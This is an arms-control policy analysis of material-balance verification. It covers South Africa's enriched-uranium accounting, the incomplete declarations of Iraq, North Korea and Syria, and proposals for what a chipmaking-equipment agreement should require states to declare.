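How many weapons could be made from 88 to 105 kilograms depends on the design. South Africa built gun-type weapons, which fire one piece of HEU into another. Cochran assumed that each used as much as 60 kilograms of 90 percent HEU, containing 54 kilograms of uranium-235. An implosion weapon, which compresses its core with explosives, needs much less, and Cochran estimated 12.5 kilograms of uranium-235 for a fairly capable design. The IAEA's planning figure is 25 kilograms, the amount at which it cannot rule out that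 a first nuclear explosive could be made.

| Uranium-235 assumed per weapon | Weapons in the inferred gap | Weapons in the 526 kg uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 54 kg (gun-type) | 1.6–1.9 | 9.7 |
| 25 kg (IAEA planning figure) | 3.5–4.2 | 21 |
| 12.5 kg (implosion) | 7.0–8.4 | 42 |

Later evidence supports the gun-type assumption. Albright (2015), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa*, a study for the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, estimates that South Africa's seven weapon cores contained 385 kilograms of HEU, or 55 kilograms each. At that rate, the gap equalled about two of the weapons South Africa knew how to build. Its engineers were still researching implosion when the programme ended.

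The gap was statistically unremarkable. It would have roughly disappeared if the tails had averaged 0.48 percent uranium-235 instead of 0.456, a difference of well under half a standard deviation. The AEC therefore maintained that the missing uranium-235 was in the tails. But the wide uncertainty could just as easily have hidden a real shortage. If the tails had averaged 0.43 percent, the gap would have been about twice as large. Cochran challenged the AEC's confidence on the grounds that, on statistics alone, a better measurement of the tails was as likely to increase the gap as to reduce it. He still urged the IAEA or the United States to accept South Africa's offer of such a measurement.

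### How the team narrowed it

Between September 1992 and September 1993, team members went back over the pilot plant's records with AEC officials, concentrating on particular periods of operation and the shutdowns between them. The IAEA reported that this produced "clarifications" that substantially reduced the discrepancy. Allowing for the uncertainties normal in such data, the agency considered it reasonable to conclude that the amount of uranium-235 in the plant's HEU, LEU and tails was consistent with the amount in the feed.

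The agency did not explain the clarifications, but Cochran's figures show why start-ups and shutdowns would be a sensible place to look. His allowance for uranium-235 building up inside the plant is about 94 kilograms, as much as the whole gap he inferred. It is also one of his least certain figures, because he did not know how long uranium took to pass through each stage of the plant, or how much the operators had recovered from inside it after the runaway reaction of 1979. Someone with the daily records could have replaced much of this guesswork with data.

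An earlier draft of the paper made a much smaller allowance for start-ups. *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran 1993) allowed for two start-ups lasting four and a half months in total and attributed 15,000 kilograms of tails to them. The published version allowed fourteen months and 37,000 kilograms, which lowered the estimate by about 56 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly enough for one gun-type weapon. The final result barely changed because Cochran had also learned that the plant had made LEU for Koeberg for six months, not eleven, which raised the estimate. The draft estimated that South Africa had 731 kilograms of HEU on hand, give or take 24, and the published version estimated 735, give or take 53.

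The plant's brief use of depleted uranium as feed could also distort the balance, since anyone who assumed that all the feed was natural uranium would have counted uranium-235 that the plant never received. To take an invented figure, if the plant had used 10,000 kilograms of depleted feed with the average enrichment of the tails, this mistake would have created a false shortage of about 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

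Ignoring chemical losses also makes an honest declaration look short. The simple equations have no term for uranium that reacts with the process gas or the walls and settles as a solid, so they count any uranium-235 lost from the enriched end of the plant as HEU that should be in store. The IAEA discusses these losses when assessing how much HEU the plant could have made, but does not list them among the reasons the discrepancy shrank, even though uranium-235 stuck in a filter is missing from both calculations.

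Albright's breakdown of the plant's output lists 144 kilograms of HEU that left the plant in process filters and another 93 kilograms in powders, all of which needed recovery. This material contained 99 kilograms of uranium-235, so overlooking it would have opened a gap about as large as the one Cochran inferred.

The inspector in the PNNL transcript goes further than the agency's report and says that "you couldn't do any U235 balance", because almost all the material was in the tails. He relied instead on the estimate of what the plant could have made, and learned what South Africa had declared only after giving his own figure. This was a good precaution, because the estimate involved so many uncertain allowances that someone who knew the declared figure could have arrived at it without meaning to. He also credits the AEC's scientists, who had spent years trying to solve the plant's chemical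 problems, and says that "we would've had no chance" without that kind of cooperation.

His account and the official report are compatible, but they suggest that the uranium-235 balance contributed little to the result and that the estimate of what the plant could have made was stronger evidence. If the balance's uncertainty was still close to 526 kilograms, almost any plausible declaration would have been consistent with it.

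The Belfer Center explains the 1993 result differently. It says the figures agreed because the agency had by then counted HEU that South Africa had used in weapons and not previously reported. This is hard to reconcile with the agency's own report, which compares the plant's possible output with the amounts in South Africa's initial report of 1991, because the initial report already included the HEU from the weapons.

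The IAEA never published the original discrepancy, the reduced one or the uncertainty in either. South African officials said that revealing how much HEU they had would not serve non-proliferation, since it was all in one place. Cochran found this unconvincing because everyone already knew that the store held enough for at least six bombs. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) wrote that the exact amount was still classified, and Polity's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024) cites a minister's statement that the enrichment level is also classified.

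### The second plant and the waste drums

The semi-commercial plant had a discrepancy too, which the IAEA thought might also come from poor measurement. In 1993 the agency said that it had given this discrepancy lower priority and would now pursue it, as far as possible during regular inspections. The lower priority made sense because nobody can use LEU directly in a weapon. Missing LEU would have mattered most if someone had fed it to the pilot plant to make HEU faster, but the semi-commercial plant was in full operation for little more than a year before HEU production ended. The agency's 1993 report gives neither the size of this discrepancy nor a cause.

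Accounting for the waste took much longer. Filters, deposits and scrap from the plants had gone into thousands of drums on a hill at Pelindaba, and the inspectors needed at least a rough estimate of the uranium in them to close the material balance. In PNNL's *South Africa*, Perricos says that a proper random sample would sometimes require reaching the last drum in the last row, and that there were cobras and pythons among the drums. The contents also varied in enrichment, so measuring one drum said little about the next.

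Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, writes that characterising some of the HEU waste took until 2012, two years after the agency's formal conclusion on South Africa. Kelley regards the leftover waste as an accounting problem and not a sign that the weapons programme might revive. This seems fair, since it would be very hard to collect a bomb's worth of HEU from thousands of contaminated drums and filters.

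The declared stock still grew, however. According to Albright, South Africa stated in 1991 that the pilot plant had produced about 921 kilograms of HEU. Over the next few years it recovered, identified or remeasured about 70 kilograms more in scrap, powders, filters and cold traps (chilled vessels that catch uranium gas). The later work on the drums added an amount that Albright estimates to be relatively small and leaves out of his totals. The first declaration was therefore about 7 percent too low by weight, even though South Africa was cooperating and the IAEA had found no evidence that anything was missing.

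### Cochran's estimate and Albright's

Albright puts the pilot plant's total output at about 990 kilograms of HEU, with an average enrichment of 68 percent. Cochran's headline figure is 735 kilograms. Most of the difference arises because Cochran did not know the average enrichment, so he expressed everything as if it were 90 percent HEU. Albright's 990 kilograms contains 677 kilograms of uranium-235, which would make about 750 kilograms of 90 percent HEU.

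The two figures also differ in scope, because Cochran's leaves out the fuel for SAFARI. With that fuel added, his estimate of what South Africa had declared is roughly 690 to 705 kilograms of uranium-235, within about 4 percent of Albright's total. This is much closer than an uncertainty of 526 kilograms would suggest, mainly because Cochran used the AEC's remark about the discrepancy to adjust his balance. Before he subtracted the gap, the balance gave 794 kilograms, about 17 percent above Albright's total. If Albright is right, the balance overstated production, as the AEC had maintained. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because South Africa still keeps the official figures secret.

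Albright's breakdown also helps explain a discrepancy that puzzled Cochran. He estimated that South Africa had enough HEU for about twelve gun-type weapons, but the AEC said there was barely enough for the six it built. Cochran suspected that much of the rest was less enriched than the designers wanted, and Albright's figures support this. Only about 478 kilograms went to the weapons programme, at an average enrichment of 87 percent, while most of the remainder was closer to 45 percent. But "barely enough" was an exaggeration, since Albright also reports that in the late 1980s South Africa had more HEU than its weapons needed and blended 92 kilograms of 90 percent material into reactor fuel.

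### What limits a balance

Each flow adds an error to the balance roughly equal to the flow's size multiplied by the error in its measured enrichment. If the AEC had known the enrichment of 990 kilograms of HEU to within half a percentage point (an invented figure), the HEU would have added about 5 kilograms of uncertainty, compared with 263 from the tails, so measuring it perfectly would have made almost no difference. The AEC would have needed to know the average enrichment of its tails about ten times more precisely to bring the overall uncertainty down to the amount of material in a single gun-type weapon.

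A balance is therefore only as precise as its worst-measured large flow, which is likely to be the one the operator had least reason to care about. In a fab, that might be scrapped wafers. Inspectors who plan to rely on a balance should find that flow early, while someone can still measure it.

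## Declarations that proved incomplete in Iraq, North Korea and Syria

Unlike South Africa, which opened its operating records to inspectors and promised them access to any site, Iraq, North Korea and Syria submitted incomplete declarations and then obstructed inspectors. The inspectors still established that all three declarations left things out, but this took much longer in some cases than in others, and they could not always find out what was missing.

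### Iraq's growth medium

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check the declarations and oversee the weapons' destruction. Iraq denied ever having had an offensive biological weapons programme and described Al Hakam, a large fermentation plant in the desert, as an animal feed factory.

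Growing bacteria requires growth medium, a mixture of nutrients. Hospital laboratories use small amounts to identify infections, but a programme making anthrax needs tonnes. Iraq had bought its medium abroad, so foreign companies held sales records that Iraq could not alter.

In autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed everything it had learned from inspections, talks with Iraq and governments willing to help. According to FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, the review included an attempt at a material balance of the equipment and growth medium Iraq had acquired. For the medium, the calculation was roughly:

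unexplained = bought abroad − still in store − credibly used

Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes in the late 1980s, and inspectors could account for about 22. That left 17 tonnes.

Iraq said its health ministry had ordered the growth medium for hospitals, and that rioters had destroyed much of the missing stock after the war. But Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so 17 tonnes would have lasted at least 85 years. The medium keeps for only about five years. Much of it had also arrived in drums of 25 kilograms or more, whereas hospital laboratories normally buy it in small jars because it spoils soon after opening.

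The review strengthened UNSCOM's suspicion that Al Hakam made biological weapons. Iraq held out for several more months. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that Iraq submitted its second "Full, Final and Complete" disclosures on biological and chemical weapons in March 1995. In April, UNSCOM told the Security Council about discrepancies in Iraq's biological account. Iraq refused to discuss them when UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, next visited Baghdad with specialists to resolve them, according to a June report from the United Nations (1995).

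On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted for the first time that it had run an offensive programme. *Unveiling the horrors* (1995), an article from that month in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, says that Iraq also gave Ekéus information about where the 17 tonnes were. The balance had already made Iraq's earlier story untenable. The article suggests that Iraq changed it because the Security Council would not consider easing the ban on Iraqi oil exports until Ekéus was satisfied.

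The July admission was itself incomplete, because Iraq still denied putting the bacteria and toxins into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then released far more information, including a large cache of documents at a chicken farm. According to *Information on biological weapons programme reported hidden*, Ekéus reported by 13 October that Iraq had filled bombs and long-range missile warheads with biological agents and deployed them.

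In another report that December, UNSCOM wrote that Iraq's "long-delayed admission" confirmed what it had long believed from its own analysis and inspections (United Nations, 1995). This seems right about the existence of the programme, but nobody could have deduced from missing growth medium that Iraq had filled warheads. The balance showed that Iraq had used a great deal of medium for something it would not declare, and inspectors needed other evidence to establish what that was.

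Iraq's growth medium is the closest precedent for reconciling imported chipmaking tools, because the work began with sellers' records outside Iraq's control. Growth medium was probably harder to account for than tools would be, because Iraq could say it had used up or lost the medium, whereas a scanner should still exist unless someone has scrapped or exported it.

### Gaps that did not mean hidden weapons

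UNSCOM never closed Iraq's accounts. In 1996 it reported, through the United Nations (1996), that "relatively minor, but highly significant, quantities" of prohibited items remained unaccounted for. Its successor, UNMOVIC, resumed inspections in November 2002. It started from UNSCOM's January 1999 report on the material balances and a review by a UN panel that March, then went back through the archive, including Iraq's own declarations. The questions still open in 2003 included:

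- about 2,160 kilograms of growth medium;
- about 1.6 tonnes of the nerve agent VX and 55 tonnes of an ingredient for making it;
- about 650 filled and 17,900 unfilled special munitions;
- the possibility that Iraq had used 6,526 fewer aerial munitions in its war with Iran than it had claimed.

Many people took such figures as evidence of hidden stocks. After the American-led invasion in March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched for more than a year and found no stockpiles. It found some chemical munitions from before 1991, but far fewer than were on the list.

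In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed many of the weapons it had not declared, without inspectors present and without keeping adequate records. This is much of the reason that Iraq, after lying about having the weapons, could not later prove that they were gone.

A material balance cannot distinguish weapons destroyed without records from weapons still hidden. Suppose a hypothetical state made 100 bombs, used 60 in a war and blew up the other 40 without recording it. Inspectors who can confirm only the 60 will find a gap of 40, the same gap they would find if the state had hidden those 40 bombs. Inspectors in Iraq did excavate some destruction sites and count bomb fragments, but it is harder to determine how much of a chemical was poured into the ground.

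Iraq's past concealment also made the innocent explanation for gaps in its declarations harder to believe. In a discussion among agency veterans that PNNL transcribed, Perricos says of South Africa that "the more transparency we have, the more we can accept certain things". Judging an ambiguous gap by a state's past openness is reasonable, but in Iraq it led people to the wrong conclusion about what remained in 2003. A state can reduce this risk by waiting for inspectors before it destroys anything it might later have to account for, including chipmaking scanners.

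### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea submitted its initial report to the IAEA on 4 May 1992, and inspections began that month. Inspectors found inconsistencies in July, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

North Korea declared a small amount of plutonium, roughly 100 grams. It said it had separated all the plutonium in a single reprocessing campaign in 1990, from fuel used in its reactor at Yongbyon. Reprocessing means dissolving used reactor fuel and chemically extracting the plutonium, which leaves liquid waste. North Korea presented the plutonium and the waste to inspectors, who took samples.

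The share of plutonium-240 in plutonium indicates how heavily a reactor irradiated the fuel it came from. In a reactor, some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. The longer the fuel stays in, the more of that plutonium absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240.

Chemical separation leaves this share unchanged, so the plutonium product and the traces left in the waste should have the same mix of isotopes if they came from the same batch. If plutonium-240 makes up 2.5 percent of the plutonium in the product but 3.5 percent of that in the waste (again, invented figures), at least some of the waste must have come from other fuel, and someone must have extracted plutonium from that fuel too.

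The IAEA found that the plutonium did not match the irradiation history North Korea had declared for the fuel. It also found that the plutonium and the waste did not match each other, or the claim that both came from a single reprocessing campaign.

Chemists can also estimate when someone separated a batch. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years, and reprocessing normally removes the americium, which resets the clock. After *t* years:

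americium-241 ÷ remaining plutonium-241 ≈ 2^(*t* ÷ 14.3) − 1

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about 5 percent one year after plutonium is separated, 10 percent after two years and 16 percent after three. If North Korea had separated its plutonium in a single campaign in 1990, all the samples should have had ratios near 10 percent in 1992. A wide spread would suggest several campaigns. The IAEA's 1993 report gives no ratios or dates, but press reports that year said the isotopes pointed to three campaigns.

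These ratios can show from a drop of waste that there was another batch, but not whether it yielded ten grams of plutonium or ten kilograms. The IAEA therefore told North Korea that it could not rule out additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms". To narrow down the amount, inspectors needed to sample the rest of the waste and see the operating records.

The agency had reason to believe that two sites at Yongbyon held waste. According to an account held by the United Nations, North Korea had tried to disguise them with planted trees and other camouflage. Inspectors briefly visited one, a building run by the military, on 14 September 1992. They saw only the part above ground, which looked like a single storey. Later information indicated that the building also had a level below ground, which was the important part, as at Vastrap in South Africa. The second site stood across the road from a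 waste store that North Korea had shown to inspectors.

North Korea refused further access, saying that the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear activities. It also objected to the agency's use of information from a third party. The agency replied that a military site was not exempt if there was reason to think it relevant, and that it could not ignore outside information about where the missing waste might be, because its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration. This was a strong answer because the agency's suspicion did not depend on another government's claims.

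On 9 February 1993 the director general formally requested access to both sites and to more records. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance and concluded that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. The director general based the case for non-compliance on North Korea's refusal to grant access, so the agency did not have to prove that hidden plutonium existed.

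North Korea began unloading the reactor's fuel in spring 1994. The IAEA wanted to set aside selected rods and measure them later, which could show how long they had been in the reactor and whether North Korea had replaced earlier fuel. In late May the Los Angeles Times (1994) quoted Blix's warning that the chance to do this "will be lost within days". North Korea finished unloading the rods without the selection the agency wanted, and part of the physical evidence was lost. Estimates at the time were that North Korea might already have separated 6 to 13 kilograms of plutonium, enough for one or perhaps two bombs. The IAEA never established the true amount.

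### Syria's repeated amendments

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared only part of its chemical weapons programme to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's inspectorate. All the chemicals it declared and shipped out in 2014 have since been destroyed, and the OPCW has verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

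OPCW staff identified gaps in Syria's chemical weapons declaration in 2014 and set up a Declaration Assessment Team to pursue them. The Syrian Network for Human Rights reports that Syria had submitted 20 amendments by October 2024, but these did not settle whether the declaration was complete. A state that amends its declaration only when inspectors raise questions can learn from those questions how much the inspectors already know.

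Chemical traces prompted some of the questions about Syria's declaration. Al-Bab's *Outstanding issues fuel suspicion Syria hiding chemical weapons* (2020) describes a sample from Barzah, a research centre in Damascus. It contained a compound that could have formed when a nerve agent or another of the convention's most tightly controlled chemicals broke down in water. Two years later, Syria had still not adequately explained it. In 2021 the OPCW opened a new issue over another chemical. Its presence might imply undeclared production, according to Global Issues' *Nearly 8 years on, 'gaps, inconsistencies, discrepancies' remain over Syria chemical weapons* (2021).

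Syria slowed inspectors down without shutting them out altogether. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) reports that the OPCW proposed consultations for May 2021 and Syria replied in August, suggesting October. Syria then refused a visa to an OPCW team member who had visited repeatedly over seven years. It had also moved gas cylinders without authorisation and ignored requests to explain why.

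Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities promised to cooperate. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (24 May 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW now has information that more than 100 others may have been involved in chemical weapons work. The Media Line's *Inspectors Warn*, summarising a New York Times report, attributes the estimate to intelligence sources and nonprofit researchers.

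The more than 100 locations are leads, and some may prove unfounded. Between March 2025 and late May 2026, OPCW teams visited more than 20 locations, took 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts. They judged that at least four of the locations they visited might have to be declared. Samples from buried, decaying barrels contained one chemical warfare agent, and a second round of sampling found another. Syrian authorities handed over 34 boxes of documents in January and three more, containing over 7,500 pages, in March.

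The clearest proof that Syria's declaration was incomplete came in May 2026, when a team visited undeclared locations in the country's northern coastal and central areas. It found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets, as well as chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. According to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, the bombs matched types used in 2017 attacks, and the rockets matched those used at Ghouta. Syria had kept at least some of these weapons out of its declaration for more than twelve years.

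Syria's new government then added 42 bombs to its declaration and destroyed them. Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, reports that the OPCW verified the destruction in August, the first time since 2014 that declared Syrian chemical weapons had been destroyed. In early November, OPCW inspectors identified what they believe to be equipment for producing or using such weapons.

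Despite the new government's cooperation, in May the OPCW still could not regard Syria's declaration as accurate and complete, with 19 of the 26 issues it had raised since 2014 unresolved. Even a willing government cannot declare what its predecessor hid from it. The OPCW's director general said in October 2025 that site visits would lead to an updated inventory (*Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(C)*, 2025). Evidence can disappear in the meantime. In early 2026 the Syrian army was investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders had vanished from a location near Aleppo. Worsening security also forced OPCW staff out of the country for several weeks in March and April.

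### Evidence, time and access

| | Iraq (biological) | North Korea | Syria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that revealed the gap | Foreign sales of growth medium | Isotopes in plutonium and waste | Inconsistent declarations and chemical traces, later munitions |
| Time from first declaration to a documented gap | About 3½ years | About 2 months | About a year or less |
| Time until the state admitted, or inspectors found, major omissions | About 4 years | Amount never established | Over 12 years |
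| Access | Broad legal rights, often obstructed | Declared sites, but not the two suspected waste sites | Negotiated and delayed until 2024, much wider since |

How quickly inspectors discovered a gap had little to do with how soon they could explain it. They found North Korea's omission fastest because the material it presented for inspection did not match its own account. But they could not measure the omission without entering places the state controlled, and North Korea had little to lose by refusing. Iraq wanted to sell oil, which gave UNSCOM leverage that the IAEA lacked over North Korea. From 2014, inspectors had good reason to doubt Syria's declaration, but they found the bombs only after the government changed.

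## Deciding which tools, parts and buildings must be declared

Inspectors can show that a declaration is incomplete only if the agreement defines what belongs on it. Suppose an agreement required states to declare "advanced chipmaking equipment" and one state left out forty older scanners. The state could say it did not consider them advanced, and inspectors could hardly prove bad faith. Scher and colleagues leave the definition of a chip production facility to a future annex, but export-control officials have spent years writing technical definitions that negotiators could borrow.

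Negotiators could also cover a wider range of equipment than export officials do. Export officials try not to catch machines that make ordinary chips, because a control can block a toolmaker's sale. A declaration only requires the owner to do some paperwork and host an occasional visit.

### Scanners alone or process tools as well

A list of immersion and EUV scanners would be short enough to check machine by machine. Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, reports an estimate that China has 343 immersion machines, including 270 ASML scanners that can make 7-nanometre processors, which include China's own AI chips. Most countries would have far fewer. But the number can grow quickly. McGuire (2025), a former White House official, told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* that China bought 90 of ASML's immersion scanners in 2024, up from 15–20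 a year in 2021 and 2022.

Process tools arguably should be declared too, because a scanner cannot make a chip by itself and making advanced chips without EUV relies more on the other machines. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) lists many of the relevant types. They include etchers that cut holes more than thirty times as deep as they are wide, machines that heat a wafer above 1,000°C for less than two milliseconds, and inspection tools that find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller.

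Process tools can also be evidence of undeclared scanners. A machine called a track coats wafers with light-sensitive material and develops the pattern after exposure, and fabs usually connect each advanced scanner to its own track. A fab that declared twenty such tracks but only fifteen scanners would need to explain the five extra tracks.

But process tools far outnumber scanners, and many of them make ordinary chips. Outside records are also weaker for some types of tool. IAPS reports that China has matched foreign equipment for simpler work such as packaging and testing chips, so inspectors could not rely on foreign sales records to count those machines.

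McGuire suggests that export controls could cover any machine that can process wafers 300 millimetres across. All advanced chip production uses wafers of that size, but so do most fabs making chips at the 90-nanometre level or below, a technology more than twenty years old, so this would be a drastic export ban. The threshold would suit a declaration better, since inspectors can see what size of wafer a machine takes. A reasonable compromise would be to require a full entry for every immersion or EUV scanner and a single line for every other 300-millimetre tool, including simpler scanners.

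### Why model names make a poor threshold

A list of models is the easiest rule to write, but it would soon go out of date. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported in July that a Shanghai company was leading mass production of Chinese immersion scanners, with deliveries to major chipmakers planned for the same year. A list drawn up in 2025 would not have included these scanners.

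Names are also easy to change. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how the Chinese memory maker CXMT escaped an American limit of 18 nanometres. The United States changed how it calculated the figure, and CXMT relabelled its process as 19 nanometres without changing the process itself.

Performance is harder to relabel. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a scanner's resolution, the smallest feature it can print in one exposure, as:

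resolution = 0.25 × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. It cannot exceed 1 in air, so a dry scanner using light of 193 nanometres, the shortest wavelength in ordinary DUV machines, cannot resolve features smaller than about 48 nanometres. In an immersion scanner, which has water under the lens, the aperture can reach about 1.35, and the limit falls to 36 nanometres. The Bureau's threshold of 45 nanometres therefore separates immersion scanners from dry ones, regardless of how their makers label them.

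The Bureau then divides immersion scanners by overlay, which is how accurately a machine aligns a new pattern with one already printed. Its strictest controls apply to scanners with an overlay error of 1.5 nanometres or less, and looser rules apply to those between 1.5 and 2.4.

Overlay matters because a fab can print finer patterns than its scanner can resolve in a single exposure by printing every other line, then filling the gaps with a second exposure. This works only if the second set of lines lands in the right place. In *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) estimate that a 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps. With immersion scanners, a fab has to repeat the dozen or so most critical steps two to four times. They estimate that Chinese fabs use 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC, the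 leading Taiwanese chipmaker, uses with EUV.

Whether a scanner is "capable of 7 nanometres" depends partly on how much time and waste its owner will accept. Fedasiuk and Torres say that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has tested a scanner designed for 28-nanometre chips on 7-nanometre production.

Owners can also improve a machine after delivery, and the maker's records may not show the changes. Better sensors, software and separate measuring equipment can reduce overlay error, and Fedasiuk and Torres report that Chinese firms legally imported scanners and then upgraded them. The Bureau controls any add-on that raises the hourly output of a restricted DUV scanner by more than 1 percent. It also warns suppliers about requests to service machines that a third party has altered for more advanced work.

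Fedasiuk and Torres want export controls based on measurable performance. A declaration should go further and include scanners regardless of their overlay, the error in aligning one chip layer with another. If it covered only scanners with an overlay below 1.5 nanometres, a machine at 1.6 could be left off the list and then brought below the threshold by an unreported upgrade. It would be safer to require the state to declare every scanner with a resolution of 45 nanometres or less, which includes all EUV machines, and to record each one's overlay. The agreement could still list known models as examples.

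### Machines that are not running

An owner could easily evade an agreement that covered only working machines by switching a scanner off the day before the declaration. Patel and colleagues point out that a buyer can have tools delivered to a warehouse and later move them into any fab. Gerke reports in *China hortet ASML-Technik* that China's stockpile of ASML equipment should cover several years of expansion, which suggests that many machines are not yet in use.

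The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as working ones until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction, and it bans anyone from destroying them without oversight. The same rule would work well for tools such as scanners, where it would prevent the problem that Iraq created by destroying weapons without keeping records. A machine under repair or stripped for parts would stay on the list, with a note of which parts were removed and where they went.

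Whoever holds a machine should have to declare it, because many holders are not chipmakers. Toolmakers keep machines for development and refurbishment, and research laboratories use them for experiments. Patel and colleagues describe Chinese firms setting up domestic tools beside foreign ones and running the same experiments on both. Resellers need particular attention. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters to be suspicious of a distributor that orders chipmaking equipment but has no factory, since somebody else must be the real user.

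### Lenses, light sources and wafer stages

A state could also keep a scanner off the list by storing it in pieces. Fedasiuk and Torres discuss a similar risk, that a buyer could evade export controls by importing components separately and assembling them at home. They consider this much harder than buying a complete machine. That is surely true for a buyer starting from nothing, but reassembly would be easier for a state that had dismantled a working scanner and kept the engineers who knew it.

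Listing every part is impossible, as an EUV scanner has more than 100,000. Patel and colleagues estimate that fewer than 100 critical components across all chipmaking equipment deserve export controls, including the optics for EUV scanners and the precision stages that hold the mask. A declaration could start with three modules for scanners: the projection lens, the light source and the stage assembly that moves the wafer. The number of extra scanners that someone could build from loose modules is then at most:

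extra scanners ≤ the smallest of (spare lenses, spare light sources, spare stage assemblies)

A stock of 5 spare lenses, 12 light sources and 7 stage assemblies (invented numbers) is enough for at most 5 complete machines. Lenses are probably the best module to track individually, because few companies can make them and a fab rarely needs a spare. Parts of a light source wear out, so even an honest fab will stock replacements.

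Spare modules can also keep a hidden scanner running. Fedasiuk and Torres say that immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML's own staff. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access*, the proposed American MATCH Act would restrict both immersion scanners and support for machines already in China. If it passes, Chinese owners will have a stronger reason to hoard modules and strip older machines for parts, and a list of complete scanners will cover less of their equipment.

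### Where one fab ends and another begins

In October 2024 Patel and colleagues described two SMIC fabs joined by a "wafer bridge", an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them. The buildings effectively operated as one fab, but US export rules treated them as two. One made advanced chips and was under sanctions, while the other officially ran only older processes and so could import equipment that the first could not. Wafers from the sanctioned building could cross the bridge, be processed on the imported machines and return.

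The Bureau of Industry and Security responded to this kind of arrangement five weeks later. Its December rule treats two buildings as a single facility if a bridge, tunnel or other connection joins them and one of them makes advanced chips. A supplier can overcome that presumption only with an official opinion that the chips in question are not advanced.

The same gap in a chip agreement would let a state declare its advanced fab accurately but leave out machines in another building, even if the fab uses them every day. Inspectors might count every tool in the fab without having any right to enter the other building.

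However, a physical connection is too narrow a test, because workers can carry wafers across a road in sealed containers. Patel and colleagues found a company linked to Huawei building a cleanroom (the filtered hall that houses a fab's machines) across the street from a sanctioned advanced fab. A better rule would cover every building that unfinished wafers enter, and every other building that could house 300-millimetre tools and is on the same site or under the same control.

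The declaration should include fabs that make older chips, because an owner's description of a building should not decide whether it is listed. McGuire testified that SMIC publicly describes several new sites as 28-nanometre fabs, while evidence suggests that they are working well below that size. Inspectors should therefore test the stated purpose of these fabs.

The declaration should also include buildings with no tools in them. A mothballed fab or empty cleanroom already has the power, water and air handling that hidden machines would need. Planned fabs should be listed because tools often arrive before production starts. Converted fabs and former sites should be listed too, to close the gap that the Circle exposed in South Africa. There is a precedent for inspecting former sites. Scher and colleagues note that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed thirteen years of inspections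 at sites where those missiles had once been made.

### A snapshot or a history

A declaration can be a snapshot of what exists on one date, or a history that also covers how each machine arrived, where it has been since, and what happened to machines no longer there. A history takes much more work to compile, but inspectors can test it far more thoroughly.

Suppose foreign suppliers' records show 100 scanners delivered to a country, and its declaration, which covers only current holdings, lists 94. The state can reply that it scrapped four and sold two. It can make up this explanation after learning which machines the inspectors know about, and nothing in its declaration will contradict it. If the agreement also required a history, the state would have to list those six machines in its initial declaration, with dates, buyers and scrapping records. Inspectors could then check each sale with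 the buyer.

A history also makes a lie harder to sustain, because a false entry must match records from shippers, customs offices, service engineers and previous owners. Some of these records already exist. For less sensitive equipment sent to certain restricted fabs, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires notice 45 days before export, a report within 30 days of installation and a yearly confirmation that the machine is not making advanced chips.

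The main objection is that honest owners will have lost some of the paperwork, especially for second-hand machines. But immersion scanners went on sale only in the mid-2000s, so their histories cover about twenty years at most. Owners should be able to write "unknown" where they have no evidence, because inspectors can investigate an admitted gap and a wrong guess could later look like a lie.

### What one entry might contain

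The details in this example are all invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Serial numbers | Machine 04417; lens L-2093; light source S-7718 |
| Maker and model | Maker A, model IM-200, immersion |
| Performance | Resolution 36 nm; overlay 2.2 nm at delivery, 1.8 nm now |
| Delivery date | 14 March 2019, to Company B |
| Locations | Fab 1, March 2019 to June 2023; Warehouse C, June 2023 to February 2024; Fab 2 since then |
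| Upgrades and repairs | New alignment sensors, May 2021; stage assembly replaced, November 2022, old one in Warehouse C |
| Present state | Idle since 2 September, awaiting a lens repair |
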